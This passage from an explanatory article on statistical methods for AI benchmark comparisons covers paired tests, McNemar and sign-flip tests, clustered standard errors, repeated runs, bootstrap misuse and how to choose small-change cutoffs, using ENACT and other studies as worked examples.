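The unpaired test is correct when the scores have no natural pairs, as when a study compares different sets of questions (ENACT compared simulated scenes with filmed ones) or independently trained models. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the short convolution, a component that combines each input with a few of its neighbors, from Mamba, a type of language model. Jiang trained eight full models and four reduced ones for one task, and four of each for two others. None of the full models corresponds to a particular reduced model, so Jiang compared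 the groups with Welch's t-test. Removing the convolution lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on one task and 6.8 on another, and had no significant effect on the third.

A cautious test's oversized standard error can also offset errors in the other direction. For example, dependence among the questions within one condition usually makes standard errors too small. But the two errors have different causes, so there's no reason to expect them to cancel.

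Overestimating the standard error is also conservative only for claims that a change had an effect. It makes non-significant results more common, and Wang and colleagues base their robustness claims partly on such results. The test therefore makes their robustness findings easier to support, while making their camera findings harder to support.

### What the caution costs

The table covers the standard case of 150 questions per condition and a standard deviation of 0.35. It shows how the correct analysis depends on the correlation, and its last column gives the actual false positive rate when a researcher uses the unpaired test anyway.

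| Correlation | Standard error of Δ | Smallest significant change | p-value for Δ = −0.06 | False positives with the unpaired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.09 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.003 | Under 0.01% |

ENACT reports a change of −0.06 for the high camera in the inverse task, which was not significant, and a larger drop in the forward task, which was. In the standard case, the inverse result has a p-value of about 0.14 with an unpaired test and about 0.04 with a paired test at a correlation of 0.5. With the paired test, the high camera would have a significant effect on both tasks, and the apparent difference between them would come from the choice of test. ENACT does not publish its correlation or standard deviation, so this is only plausible.

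The robustness results could change too. Wang and colleagues report p-values of at least 0.2 for all the rendering variants. An unpaired p-value of 0.2 corresponds to a paired p-value of about 0.07 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 0.01 if it is 0.75. Pairing affects the standard error and not Δ, so the changes would be just as small, but a paired analysis might have found that some of them were real.

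Pairing reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of questions when the correlation is 0.5, and as much as quadrupling it when the correlation is 0.75. It requires no extra model runs, which matters when cost limits the sample, as it did for ENACT.

A paired t-test has almost no disadvantage if the correlation between paired scores is zero. It has fewer degrees of freedom than an unpaired test, but with 150 questions this raises the cutoff by less than 0.01 standard errors. So when both conditions use the same questions and the score for each question is available, there is little statistical reason to ignore the pairs.

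### Data noise and prediction noise

How much pairing helps in practice depends on where the noise comes from. Wang measured this using millions of answers from language models, and compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The analysis splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

In Miller's notation, the data variance is Var(x), the spread of the question means, and the prediction variance is the variance of ε, averaged over the questions. The variance of the difference between two conditions splits the same way. Pairing reduces the data variance of the difference, because the difficulty that a question has in both conditions cancels out. It can't reduce the prediction variance, because the ε terms in the two conditions are independent. Averaging several runs per question reduces the prediction variance but not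 the data variance.

Wang illustrates the combination with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The difference between its score and a similar model's has a standard error √2 times as large, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the difference needed for significance, 11 percentage points.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
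|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing and averaging work much better together than separately. Suppose that every score is 0 or 1, the question means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the means in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.9. Each score then has a variance of 1/4, with 1/12 from the data and 1/6 from prediction noise. The covariance is 0.9 × 1/12 = 0.075, so prediction noise lowers the correlation between single-run scores to 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.3.

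Averaging ten runs per question cuts the prediction variance to 1/60, which lowers the total variance to 0.1 and raises the correlation to 0.75. On 164 questions, the difference needed for significance would be about 11 points with neither method, 9 with pairing alone, 7 with averaging alone, and 3 with both. This is close to Wang's pattern, although it is calculated from invented numbers.

Wang's results also give some support to a correlation of 0.5 as a working assumption. On most of the benchmarks, the paired variance of the difference between two models was about the same as the variance of one model's score. That is half the unpaired variance, which is the reduction a correlation of 0.5 would produce. These comparisons are between different models, each answering once per question. An ablation compares a model with itself, and Wang expects pairing to help more in controlled experiments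 on similar models.

One of Wang's examples is a controlled experiment of this kind. Researchers started two training runs from the same model and tested both during training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the runs. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. When Wang also averaged the scores from five consecutive points in training, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

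Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in the paired comparisons, so averaging is often worthwhile. It would probably help much less for ENACT, because Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their main evaluation to make the outputs reproducible. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. This removes most of the random part of each score, so independent sessions make only the small remaining part independent.

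Setting the temperature to 0 can leave the total noise unchanged. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a normal temperature, the variance of 1/4 is one-third data noise and two-thirds prediction noise. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question mean becomes 0 or 1. The variance is still 1/4, but it is all data noise, which averaging repeated answers to the same question can't reduce. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a benchmark on predicting what short programs do. Data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same. In a low-temperature ablation, pairing is therefore the main way to reduce the noise without adding questions.

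All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Partial-credit scores such as ENACT's pairwise accuracy could have a different balance of noise. Researchers running an ablation can easily calculate the correlation from question-level scores, so they don't have to rely on a typical value.

### Three paired tests

The paired t-test is the simplest replacement for Welch's test. The researcher subtracts the baseline score from the variant score on each question, then tests whether the average difference is zero. If d is the list of differences and s_d is their standard deviation, then

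t = Δ / (s_d / √n)

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose a model scores 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on five baseline questions, and 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on the same questions in the variant. The differences are 0, −0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. Their mean is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.27, so the standard error is 0.12 and t is −1.63. An unpaired test on the same scores has a standard error of 0.26 and a t of −0.76. The variances are included correctly without any separate calculation of the covariance, because s_d already reflects how closely the two conditions agree.

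When every score is 0 or 1, a researcher can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the discordant questions, meaning those that the model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. In the earlier comparison of 70 right answers against 62 out of 100, which had an unpaired p-value of about 0.23, the answers might break down like this:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
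|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 2 | 28 |

The 88 questions with the same result in both conditions don't show which condition is better. Of the 12 discordant questions, 10 favor the baseline and 2 favor the variant. If the change had no effect, each discordant question would be equally likely to favor either condition. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then be about 0.039, so the drop is significant.

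The same totals of 70 and 62 can also come from 20 questions favoring the baseline and 12 favoring the variant, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. Both tables produce the same two accuracies, so a reader can't reconstruct a paired test from the published scores.

For partial credit, a sign-flip permutation test follows the same logic. If the change of condition had no effect, the labels "baseline" and "variant" would be interchangeable on every question, so each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher flips signs at random, recalculates the mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed Δ.

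In the five-question example, only two differences are nonzero, so their signs have four equally likely combinations. Two of these give a mean of 0.2 or −0.2, which makes the p-value 0.5. The paired t-test gives 0.18 for the same data. Neither result is significant, but the gap shows how poor the t-test's approximation can be with so few questions. With 150 questions, the two tests usually agree closely.

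A permutation test would also remove the mismatch between ENACT's step-weighted Δ and a t-test's equal weighting of questions. The researcher can swap the two conditions' results for a whole question and recalculate the step-weighted accuracy each time, so the p-value refers to the same Δ shown in the heatmap.

In *SEE*, Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis (2026) used these tests to evaluate their method, in which a vision-language model that is unsure of its first answer zooms in on parts of the image and answers again. They compared the new answers with the original ones on the same questions, using McNemar's test for multiple-choice benchmarks and a sign-flip test with 10,000 permutations for a benchmark with partial credit.

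For one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the method raised accuracy by 5.8 points on 191 questions about small objects, with a p-value of 0.003. That gain is 11 questions, and the p-value is consistent with 12 answers changing from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. An unpaired test of the same gain would give a p-value between about 0.13 and 0.24 for any starting accuracy from 60% to 80%. Pairing helps unusually much here because the method keeps every answer the model was confident about, so those questions score the same in both conditions.

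All three tests pair the scores by question, so anyone who drops an unreadable answer from one condition has to drop the same question from the other.

### Detecting small drops in compressed models

The same dependence matters when a company modifies a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and needs to know whether it still answers as well as before. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a version of McNemar's test for this purpose in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They compare the situation to medical studies that test the same patients before and after a treatment. The original and modified models answer the same questions, so their accuracies are not independent, even though the models run separately.

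With no true change, the paired variance of the difference is the share of discordant questions divided by the number of questions, n. Kübler and colleagues give typical values of 50% accuracy and 10% discordant questions. With these values, the paired variance is 0.1/n and the unpaired formula gives 0.5/n, so the unpaired standard error is too large by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between the models' scores, which is higher than Wang's typical value for different models, as expected for nearly identical models.

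One study tested modified versions of several open-weight models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. For Llama-3.1 8B, storing intermediate results as 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, and the one-tailed p-value was about 0.00002. An unpaired calculation on the same data gives a standard error of about 0.44 points and a one-tailed p-value of about 0.04, which makes the evidence for a drop look borderline.

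The same modification lowered the accuracy of a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, by only 0.29 points, and Kübler and colleagues still classified the model as significantly worse. This result is less secure because the p-value was 0.025 in a one-tailed test on the pooled questions, so a two-tailed test would give about 0.05. They also counted a model as worse if any one of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which makes false positives more likely.

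As a check, Kübler and colleagues made changes that in theory should have no effect, such as rerunning the same model or using different hardware. The test did not flag any of these models as worse. Even at temperature 0, though, the plain rerun changed the scores of 1.3% of the questions, because tiny rounding errors can add up and alter an answer. So ENACT's temperature setting may not have made the answers fully repeatable. Kübler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reasoning models' accuracy varied by up to 9% between runs that should have been equivalent.

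Since only discordant questions carry information about a change, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to be discordant. They ran the original 8B model ten times on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, at a temperature slightly above 0, and found 5,604 questions whose result never varied. Removing those questions shortened the benchmark by almost half but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 discordant questions from the 8-bit comparison.

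A team with a limited budget could use the same approach for an ablation, choosing questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. But Δ is larger on such a subset than on the full benchmark, because the subset excludes questions whose results never change. A change of 0.05 on the selected questions might be only 0.03 on the full benchmark.

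## What counts as an independent observation

A paired test accounts for dependence between the baseline and variant scores, but every t-test, paired or unpaired, also assumes that the observations within a sample are independent. The variance of a mean is s²/n because independent errors tend to cancel. If the errors are positively correlated, they cancel less, and dividing by n gives a standard error that is too small.

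Benchmark data can violate the independence assumption when questions share a source, when a model answers the same question several times, or when a researcher resamples one set of scores to produce thousands of averages.

### Questions from the same source

Reading-comprehension benchmarks usually ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. For such benchmarks, Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

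SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the usual standard error and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If questions from one passage tend to score on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Otherwise, the products roughly cancel.

Suppose 100 questions come in 50 pairs, and a model gets both questions right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half. The usual standard error is 0.05. Each question has one partner, and the product of their deviations from the mean score is 0.25, so the sum over all 100 questions is 25. Dividing by 100² gives 0.0025, and the clustered standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.071. This equals the standard error for 50 independent questions because the second question in each pair adds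 no information.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions per cluster | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (math questions, each in ten languages) | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

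When the clusters are equal in size, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. Clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ_w

where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ_w is the correlation between scores within a cluster. (This is a different quantity from ρ, the correlation between the baseline and variant scores.) Working backwards from Miller's ratios gives a ρ_w of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

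ENACT's clusters are its 29 activity recordings. If 150 questions are spread evenly over them, m is about 5.17. With a ρ_w of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4.17 × 0.2 = 1.83, and its square root is 1.35. The standard error of a mean score is therefore about 35% larger than the usual formula gives, and the 150 questions give about as much information as 82 independent ones.

Adding questions from the same recordings helps less and less. The full benchmark has about 4,500 questions per task, but with the same ρ_w they are equivalent to only about 141 independent ones. No number of questions from 29 recordings could be equivalent to more than 29 / 0.2 = 145, so Wang and colleagues would need more recordings to learn much more about household activities in general.

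The 0.2 is an assumption. There is reason to expect a positive correlation, because questions from one recording share rooms, objects and often some images. Two random sets of nine frames from a recording with 30 key frames share 2.7 frames on average.

Measured correlations vary widely across other benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, where each cluster is one school math problem with different names and numbers filled in. The correlation was only about 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified, where each cluster is the set of tasks from one software repository. ENACT probably lies between these values, since its questions are more varied than copies of one template but come from a single scene.

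Qiu also measured the effect of ignoring the clusters. The score on 100 GSM-Symbolic problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The usual 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Drawing 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

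Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. When Qiu tried a method that resamples whole clusters, its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates, 85% with ten, and 53% with two repositories. ENACT's 29 recordings are probably enough, but its test on filmed scenes has only three. Each score in that test is based on 60 questions, which would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones if ρ_w were 0.2. Qiu handles such cases by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark.

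A group of similar questions isn't a cluster in this sense if the number sampled from it is fixed in advance. ENACT's short questions are all fairly easy and its long ones are all fairly hard, but Wang and colleagues sampled exactly 50 of each length, so chance can't change the mix. Qiu showed the effect of fixing the mix on MATH-500, a set of math problems grouped by subject and difficulty. The usual intervals were much too narrow when the mix of groups varied from sample to sample, but wide enough when it was fixed.

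A fixed mix of lengths makes Welch's test slightly too cautious, because the standard deviations it uses include the spread between lengths. Judging by GPT-5 mini's forward scores at lengths 3, 6 and 9, removing this spread would lower the standard error by about 12% in the standard case of 150 questions and a standard deviation of 0.35.

### Clusters in a paired comparison

A researcher who runs Welch's test on clustered, paired data ignores both the clustering, which usually makes the p-value too small, and the pairing, which usually makes it too large. How much these errors offset each other depends on the data.

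Pairing cancels whatever makes a recording equally hard in both conditions, such as a cluttered kitchen. But the effect of the change can vary between recordings. A high camera that hides the inside of a sink may lower every score from a dishwashing activity without affecting scores from a gardening activity. The differences between paired scores are then still clustered, although often less strongly than the scores themselves.

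Miller's standard error for this case works from the differences, d:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (dᵢ − Δ) )² )

For each cluster, the researcher subtracts Δ from each difference, adds up the results, and squares the total. To get the standard error, the researcher sums these squares across clusters, takes the square root, and divides by n.

If both conditions have the same variance, the correct variance of Δ is Welch's variance multiplied by

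(1 − ρ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ_w)

where ρ_w is now the correlation of the differences within a recording. The table applies this to the standard case with 29 recordings and a ρ of 0.5. A correct test would have a false positive rate of 5%.

| Correlation of differences within a recording | Correct standard error of Δ | False positives with Welch's test | False positives with an ordinary paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
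| 0 | 0.029 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.047 | 9% | 23% |

The two mistakes cancel exactly when ρ_w is 0.24. Below that value Welch's test is too conservative, and above it the test gives too many false positives.

The last column shows the risk of fixing only one of the mistakes. Replacing Welch's test with an ordinary paired test makes the analysis less conservative but still ignores the clustering, which can make the results less reliable than before. ENACT's lens results are fairly safe in any of these cases, since a Welch p-value of 0.01 would correspond to about 0.03 even with a ρ_w of 0.4.

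A researcher can also handle pairs and clusters together by averaging the differences within each recording and running a paired t-test on the 29 averages. This gives each recording equal weight and raises the cutoff for significance only from 1.98 to 2.05 standard errors. The equivalent sign-flip test flips the signs of all the differences from a recording at once.

### Several answers to one question

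Researchers often ask each question several times to reduce prediction noise. The sound way to use the extra answers is to average them and treat the average as one score. Miller shows that with K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the mean is

(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

In Miller's example, each answer scores 0 or 1, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one lowers the variance by a third, and sampling four lowers it by half. No number of answers can lower it by more than two-thirds.

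Miller warns against pooling all nK answers as if each came from a separate question. Answers to the same question form a cluster, and in the example their correlation is 1/3. With ten answers per question, the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the pooled standard error is half what it should be. The problem is worse at temperature 0, where answers to the same question are nearly identical. Ten identical answers per question would add no information beyond the first, but would reduce the pooled standard error to about a third of what it should be.

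In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran eight models three times each on 105 math problems at a temperature of 0.7. Using three runs instead of one lowered the standard error of a model's accuracy by only about 5%. The correlation between a model's answers to the same problem averaged 0.68, and the design effect formula then predicts a reduction of about 11%, so the benefit is modest either way.

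The extra runs affected the rankings but did not change any of the significance results. 10 of the 12 single-run rankings differed from the three-run ranking in the order of at least one pair of models. The three-run ranking is a better guide to how the models rank on these 105 problems than to how they would rank on new ones.

For their main comparisons, Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for repeated answers to the same problem, but their simpler accuracy intervals treat each answer as if it came from a separate question. They report an accuracy of 79.7% for Grok-4, with an interval from 74.9% to 83.8%, which matches the formula's result for 315 separate questions. Allowing for the correlation between repeats would widen this interval to roughly 72% to 86%.

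A related mistake is to measure only how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. Wang and colleagues did three runs on a 2,304-question subset of ENACT, adding random errors to the action descriptions each time. The standard deviation of pairwise accuracy was at most 2.6 points, and they conclude that the findings are "stable across activities". The runs show that small errors in the descriptions matter little, but they all used the same activities, so their agreement can't show whether the findings would hold for other activities.

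Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, publishes intervals of this kind, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on its leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, but they do make the ranking less certain.)

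Reporting both the standard deviation between runs and the sampling error is safest. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates models on a reduced sample of a larger dataset, lists the two separately for 28 results, and neither was larger in every case.

### Conditions that a whole run shares

Kübler and colleagues found that small rounding errors can change a model's answers even at temperature 0. Errors that affect each answer separately are ordinary prediction noise, and their effect on the mean shrinks as the number of questions grows. Other causes affect a whole run. The provider may update its software between the baseline and variant runs, or send them to different hardware, which can move many scores in the same direction. Using fresh sessions doesn't prevent this, because all the sessions in a run share the same conditions.

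Suppose a random shift with a standard deviation of two points is added to every score in a run, with a separate shift for each run. These shifts add variation to Δ with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028, regardless of the number of questions. Welch's test can't detect this variation, because a shift leaves the spread of scores within its run unchanged. The false positive rate would be about 11% in the standard case. It would rise to about 42% with 1,500 questions, because the test's standard error shrinks as questions are added but the variation from the shifts doesn't.

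Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing used language models as judges in place of the voters. When one judge with one prompt scored the matches, the usual 95% intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target value only 78% of the time. The choice of judge and prompt shifts every score in the same direction, and adding matches doesn't average out that shift.

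In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. These figures shouldn't be applied directly to an ablation like ENACT's. Judges caused most of the extra variation in the safety data, whereas ENACT checks answers with a program. Messing's corrected errors also allow for new judges and prompts, which is too cautious if a researcher only cares about a particular set of them.

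The figures also describe a single score, whereas an ablation measures the difference between two. A prompt that raises the baseline and the variant equally has no effect on Δ. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with no judge, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance even in a single score.

Researchers can reduce shifts between runs by mixing the two conditions, for example by sending the model the baseline and variant versions of each question one after the other, in random order. Running the baseline again on another day would show how large the shifts are. Wang and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5 mini, which protects against changes to the model but not to the hardware or software that runs it. If they compared all twelve variants with a single baseline run, an unusually good or bad baseline would also move all twelve values of Δ in the same direction.

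### Tests on resampled averages

Bootstrapping estimates a standard error by resampling. The researcher draws n scores at random from the n observed scores, allowing repeats, and records their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of these means estimates the standard error.

Some researchers then run Welch's test on the means themselves, as if each were a new observation. If there are B resamples per condition, the means have standard deviations of about SE_A and SE_B, the standard errors for the two conditions. Welch's formula divides their squares by B, which gives

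t ≈ Δ / √(SE_A²/B + SE_B²/B) = √B × Δ / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The last fraction is the correct t, and the test multiplies it by √B. The researcher chooses B, and a larger B gives a smaller p-value. The table shows this effect for a one-point change in the standard case, where the correct p-value is about 0.80.

| Resamples per condition | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | 0.44 |
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.014 |
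| 1,000 | −7.8 | Below 10⁻¹³ |
| 5,000 | −17.5 | Below 10⁻⁶⁰ |

With 5,000 resamples, any difference larger than about 0.03 times the correct standard error is significant. If the two conditions had equal true means, the test would give a significant result about 98% of the time.

Lin and Zhang (2026) used this procedure and described it openly in *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*. They built EROS, a system that edits images to evoke a chosen emotion, and compared it with a system built from large general-purpose models. When both systems succeeded in the same round of editing, participants preferred the EROS image 52.39% of the time. Lin and Zhang report that this differs from 50% (p < 0.001).

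The experiment had 35 participants who each rated 20 images, so there were at most 700 choices. Even if all 700 were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the p-value about 0.21, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

Other results in the same study are better supported. EROS succeeded in the first round 74.9% of the time, against 69.4% for the other system. An unpaired test with 700 trials per system gives a p-value of about 0.02, although this ignores the pairing by image and the clustering by participant. Lin and Zhang have published their data, so readers can run a test that accounts for both.

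Testing averages is legitimate when each average uses different data. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, also ran Welch's tests on 5,000 averages per condition, but they say the averages came from non-overlapping sets of test questions. Splitting the same questions into more sets makes each set smaller and its average noisier, which offsets the larger number of averages. All 12 comparisons between variants of their methods had p-values of at least 0.3, which fits their description and would be very unlikely if they had reused the data as heavily as a bootstrap does.

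A bootstrap gives a valid confidence interval for Δ without a t-test. The researcher calculates Δ in each resample and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. More resamples make the ends of this interval more precise but don't make it systematically narrower. For an ablation like ENACT's, the researcher should resample whole recordings and keep the baseline and variant scores for each question together.

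## What counts as a small change

A standard error shows how precisely a study has measured Δ, but not whether Δ is large enough to matter. Many studies judge that with a small-change threshold, such as ENACT's cutoff of 0.05 on |Δ|.

"Small" can mean too small to matter in practice, too small for the study to detect, or small compared with the spread of the question-level scores. A change can be small in some of these senses and not in others. For example, in the standard case of 150 questions per condition and a standard deviation of 0.35, Welch's test would miss a true drop of 0.08 about half the time. That drop is 0.23 standard deviations, which counts as "small" on a scale that psychologists often use. But an engineer choosing a camera for a robot would probably care about losing eight points of accuracy.

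### ENACT's cutoff

Wang and colleagues state the cutoff in one sentence of the main text and repeat it in an appendix, where they describe the label as qualitative. They give no reason for 0.05 in either place, and the conference version repeats the main-text sentence unchanged. They also don't say whether they chose it before seeing the results. The cutoff is therefore a convention, but because they state it openly, readers can apply a different one to any Δ in the paper.

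ENACT's main results give some idea of how large a difference of 0.05 is. GPT-5 mini's forward accuracy drops 5.3 points when the questions grow from six steps to seven. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is less than 5 points in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and length, so replacing the larger model with the smaller one would usually count as a small change by this cutoff. The cutoff may be acceptable for deciding whether simulated images are good enough to use, but it would be too coarse for ranking models.

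Wang and colleagues don't apply the cutoff everywhere. They describe InternVL3.5-241B's accuracy on filmed scenes as similar to its accuracy in the simulator, but the two differ by more than 0.05 in 5 of the 16 combinations. On inverse questions of length 4, the model scored 88.3% on the filmed scenes and 70.1% in the simulator, a gap of 18 points that isn't small by the paper's own standard. The filmed scenes had different questions, so easier questions or chance could explain the gap.

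### Practical cutoffs

The most useful cutoffs are based on a practical decision, such as how much accuracy a company can give up for speed. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware, sets accuracy targets of 99% or 99.9% of a reference model's score. If the reference model scores 70%, the targets allow a loss of 0.7 or 0.07 percentage points.

These targets are relative, whereas ENACT's cutoff is absolute. A loss of five points is about 6% of GPT-5 mini's forward score at length 3 and about 11% of its forward score at length 9. An absolute cutoff therefore allows a larger relative loss on questions where the model scores lower.

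Companies and researchers who compress models also have to decide how much accuracy they can lose, but rarely state a limit. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a numerical margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that came from the results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

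Choosing a margin after seeing the results can change the conclusion. For part of the audit, Singh first used each source's largest reported loss as its margin and found that five of the claims rested on too few questions. Singh later withdrew that analysis because no one had adopted those losses as a standard. With the audit's planned margin of 2 points, only one of the 11 claims Singh could assess rested on too few questions.

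Researchers can set a margin in advance and still have a weak reason for it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether eight models with similar scores are equivalent, using a margin of 5 points. It argues that 5 points would hardly matter to someone choosing a model, because these models differ from a higher-fidelity group by 30 to 48 points. Five points is small compared with that gap, but it could still matter to someone choosing among the eight. The paper also repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points, which lets readers see how much the results depend on the margin.

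*The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses a margin of 10 points of success probability for small changes. An internal protocol records this margin, but the study's archive contains no justification for it based on deployment costs or statistical power.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a 5-point margin for calling two conditions equivalent, but one of the theories it tests predicts an effect as small as 5 points. A result of "equivalent within 5 points" is therefore compatible with that theory, as the paper acknowledges.

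### Cutoffs relative to the spread of scores

When there is no practical basis for a cutoff, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

d = Δ / s

Cohen suggested treating a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large when researchers have nothing better to go on. In the standard case, ENACT's cutoff of 0.05 gives a d of 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.14, which is below Cohen's "small". A d of 0.2 would be a change of 0.07.

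For scores of 0 or 1, Cohen proposed a separate measure, h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₂) − 2 arcsin(√p₁)

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A drop from 70% to 65% has an h of about −0.11, and a drop from 99% to 94% has one of about −0.29. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 treats these five-point drops alike, although the first raises the error rate from 30% to 35% and the second raises it from 1% to 6%.

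Two recent studies set their margins using the spread of scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point rating scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. It also justifies this margin as smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses a margin of 0.25 on a 5-point scale, or about 0.28 standard deviations. The study describes this as conservative compared with a common rule of thumb that sets the threshold for practical significance at half a standard deviation.

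That rule of thumb works badly for benchmark accuracy. Half a standard deviation in the standard case is 0.175, so a loss of 17 points would count as small. The drop of 0.13 that Wang and colleagues found for the high camera would also count as small.

The spread of scores, and therefore d, depends on which questions the researchers included. ENACT's ablations mix easy questions of length 3 with hard ones of length 9, which widens the spread and lowers d. If Wang and colleagues had used only one length, the same loss of accuracy could have had a larger d, although it would matter no more to a user.

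The value of d also depends on the choice of standard deviation. A paired analysis might divide Δ by the standard deviation of the differences, which is s√(2(1 − ρ)) when both conditions have standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ. When ρ is 0.5, this equals s, so a change of 0.05 still has a d of 0.14. Raising ρ to 0.75 reduces the standard deviation of the differences to 0.25 and increases d to 0.20 for the same change. A study that reports d should therefore also report Δ and the standard deviation it used.

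### Changes too small to detect

A change may also count as small if researchers cannot distinguish it from noise. The usual threshold is the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true change that would give a statistically significant result with a stated probability, called the test's power. Most researchers aim for a power of 80%.

The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest significant change. In the standard case, an observed change is significant if it is more than about 0.080 from zero. If the true change were exactly 0.080, chance would push about half of the observed changes below that line. For 80% of them to pass it, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

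minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

In the standard case, the standard error is 0.040 and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.11. For 90% power it is about 0.13.

Solving the formula for the number of questions per condition gives

n = 2s² × (2.8 / Δ)²

Detecting a true change of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 770 questions per condition in an unpaired test. A paired test needs 1 − ρ times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the requirement to about 385. With 150 questions per condition, an unpaired test has only about 23% power to detect the same change.

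Low power also makes significant results overstate the true effect. If the true change is 0.05, a result in the standard case has to be at least 0.080 to be significant, and the significant results in the right direction average about 0.10, twice the true change.

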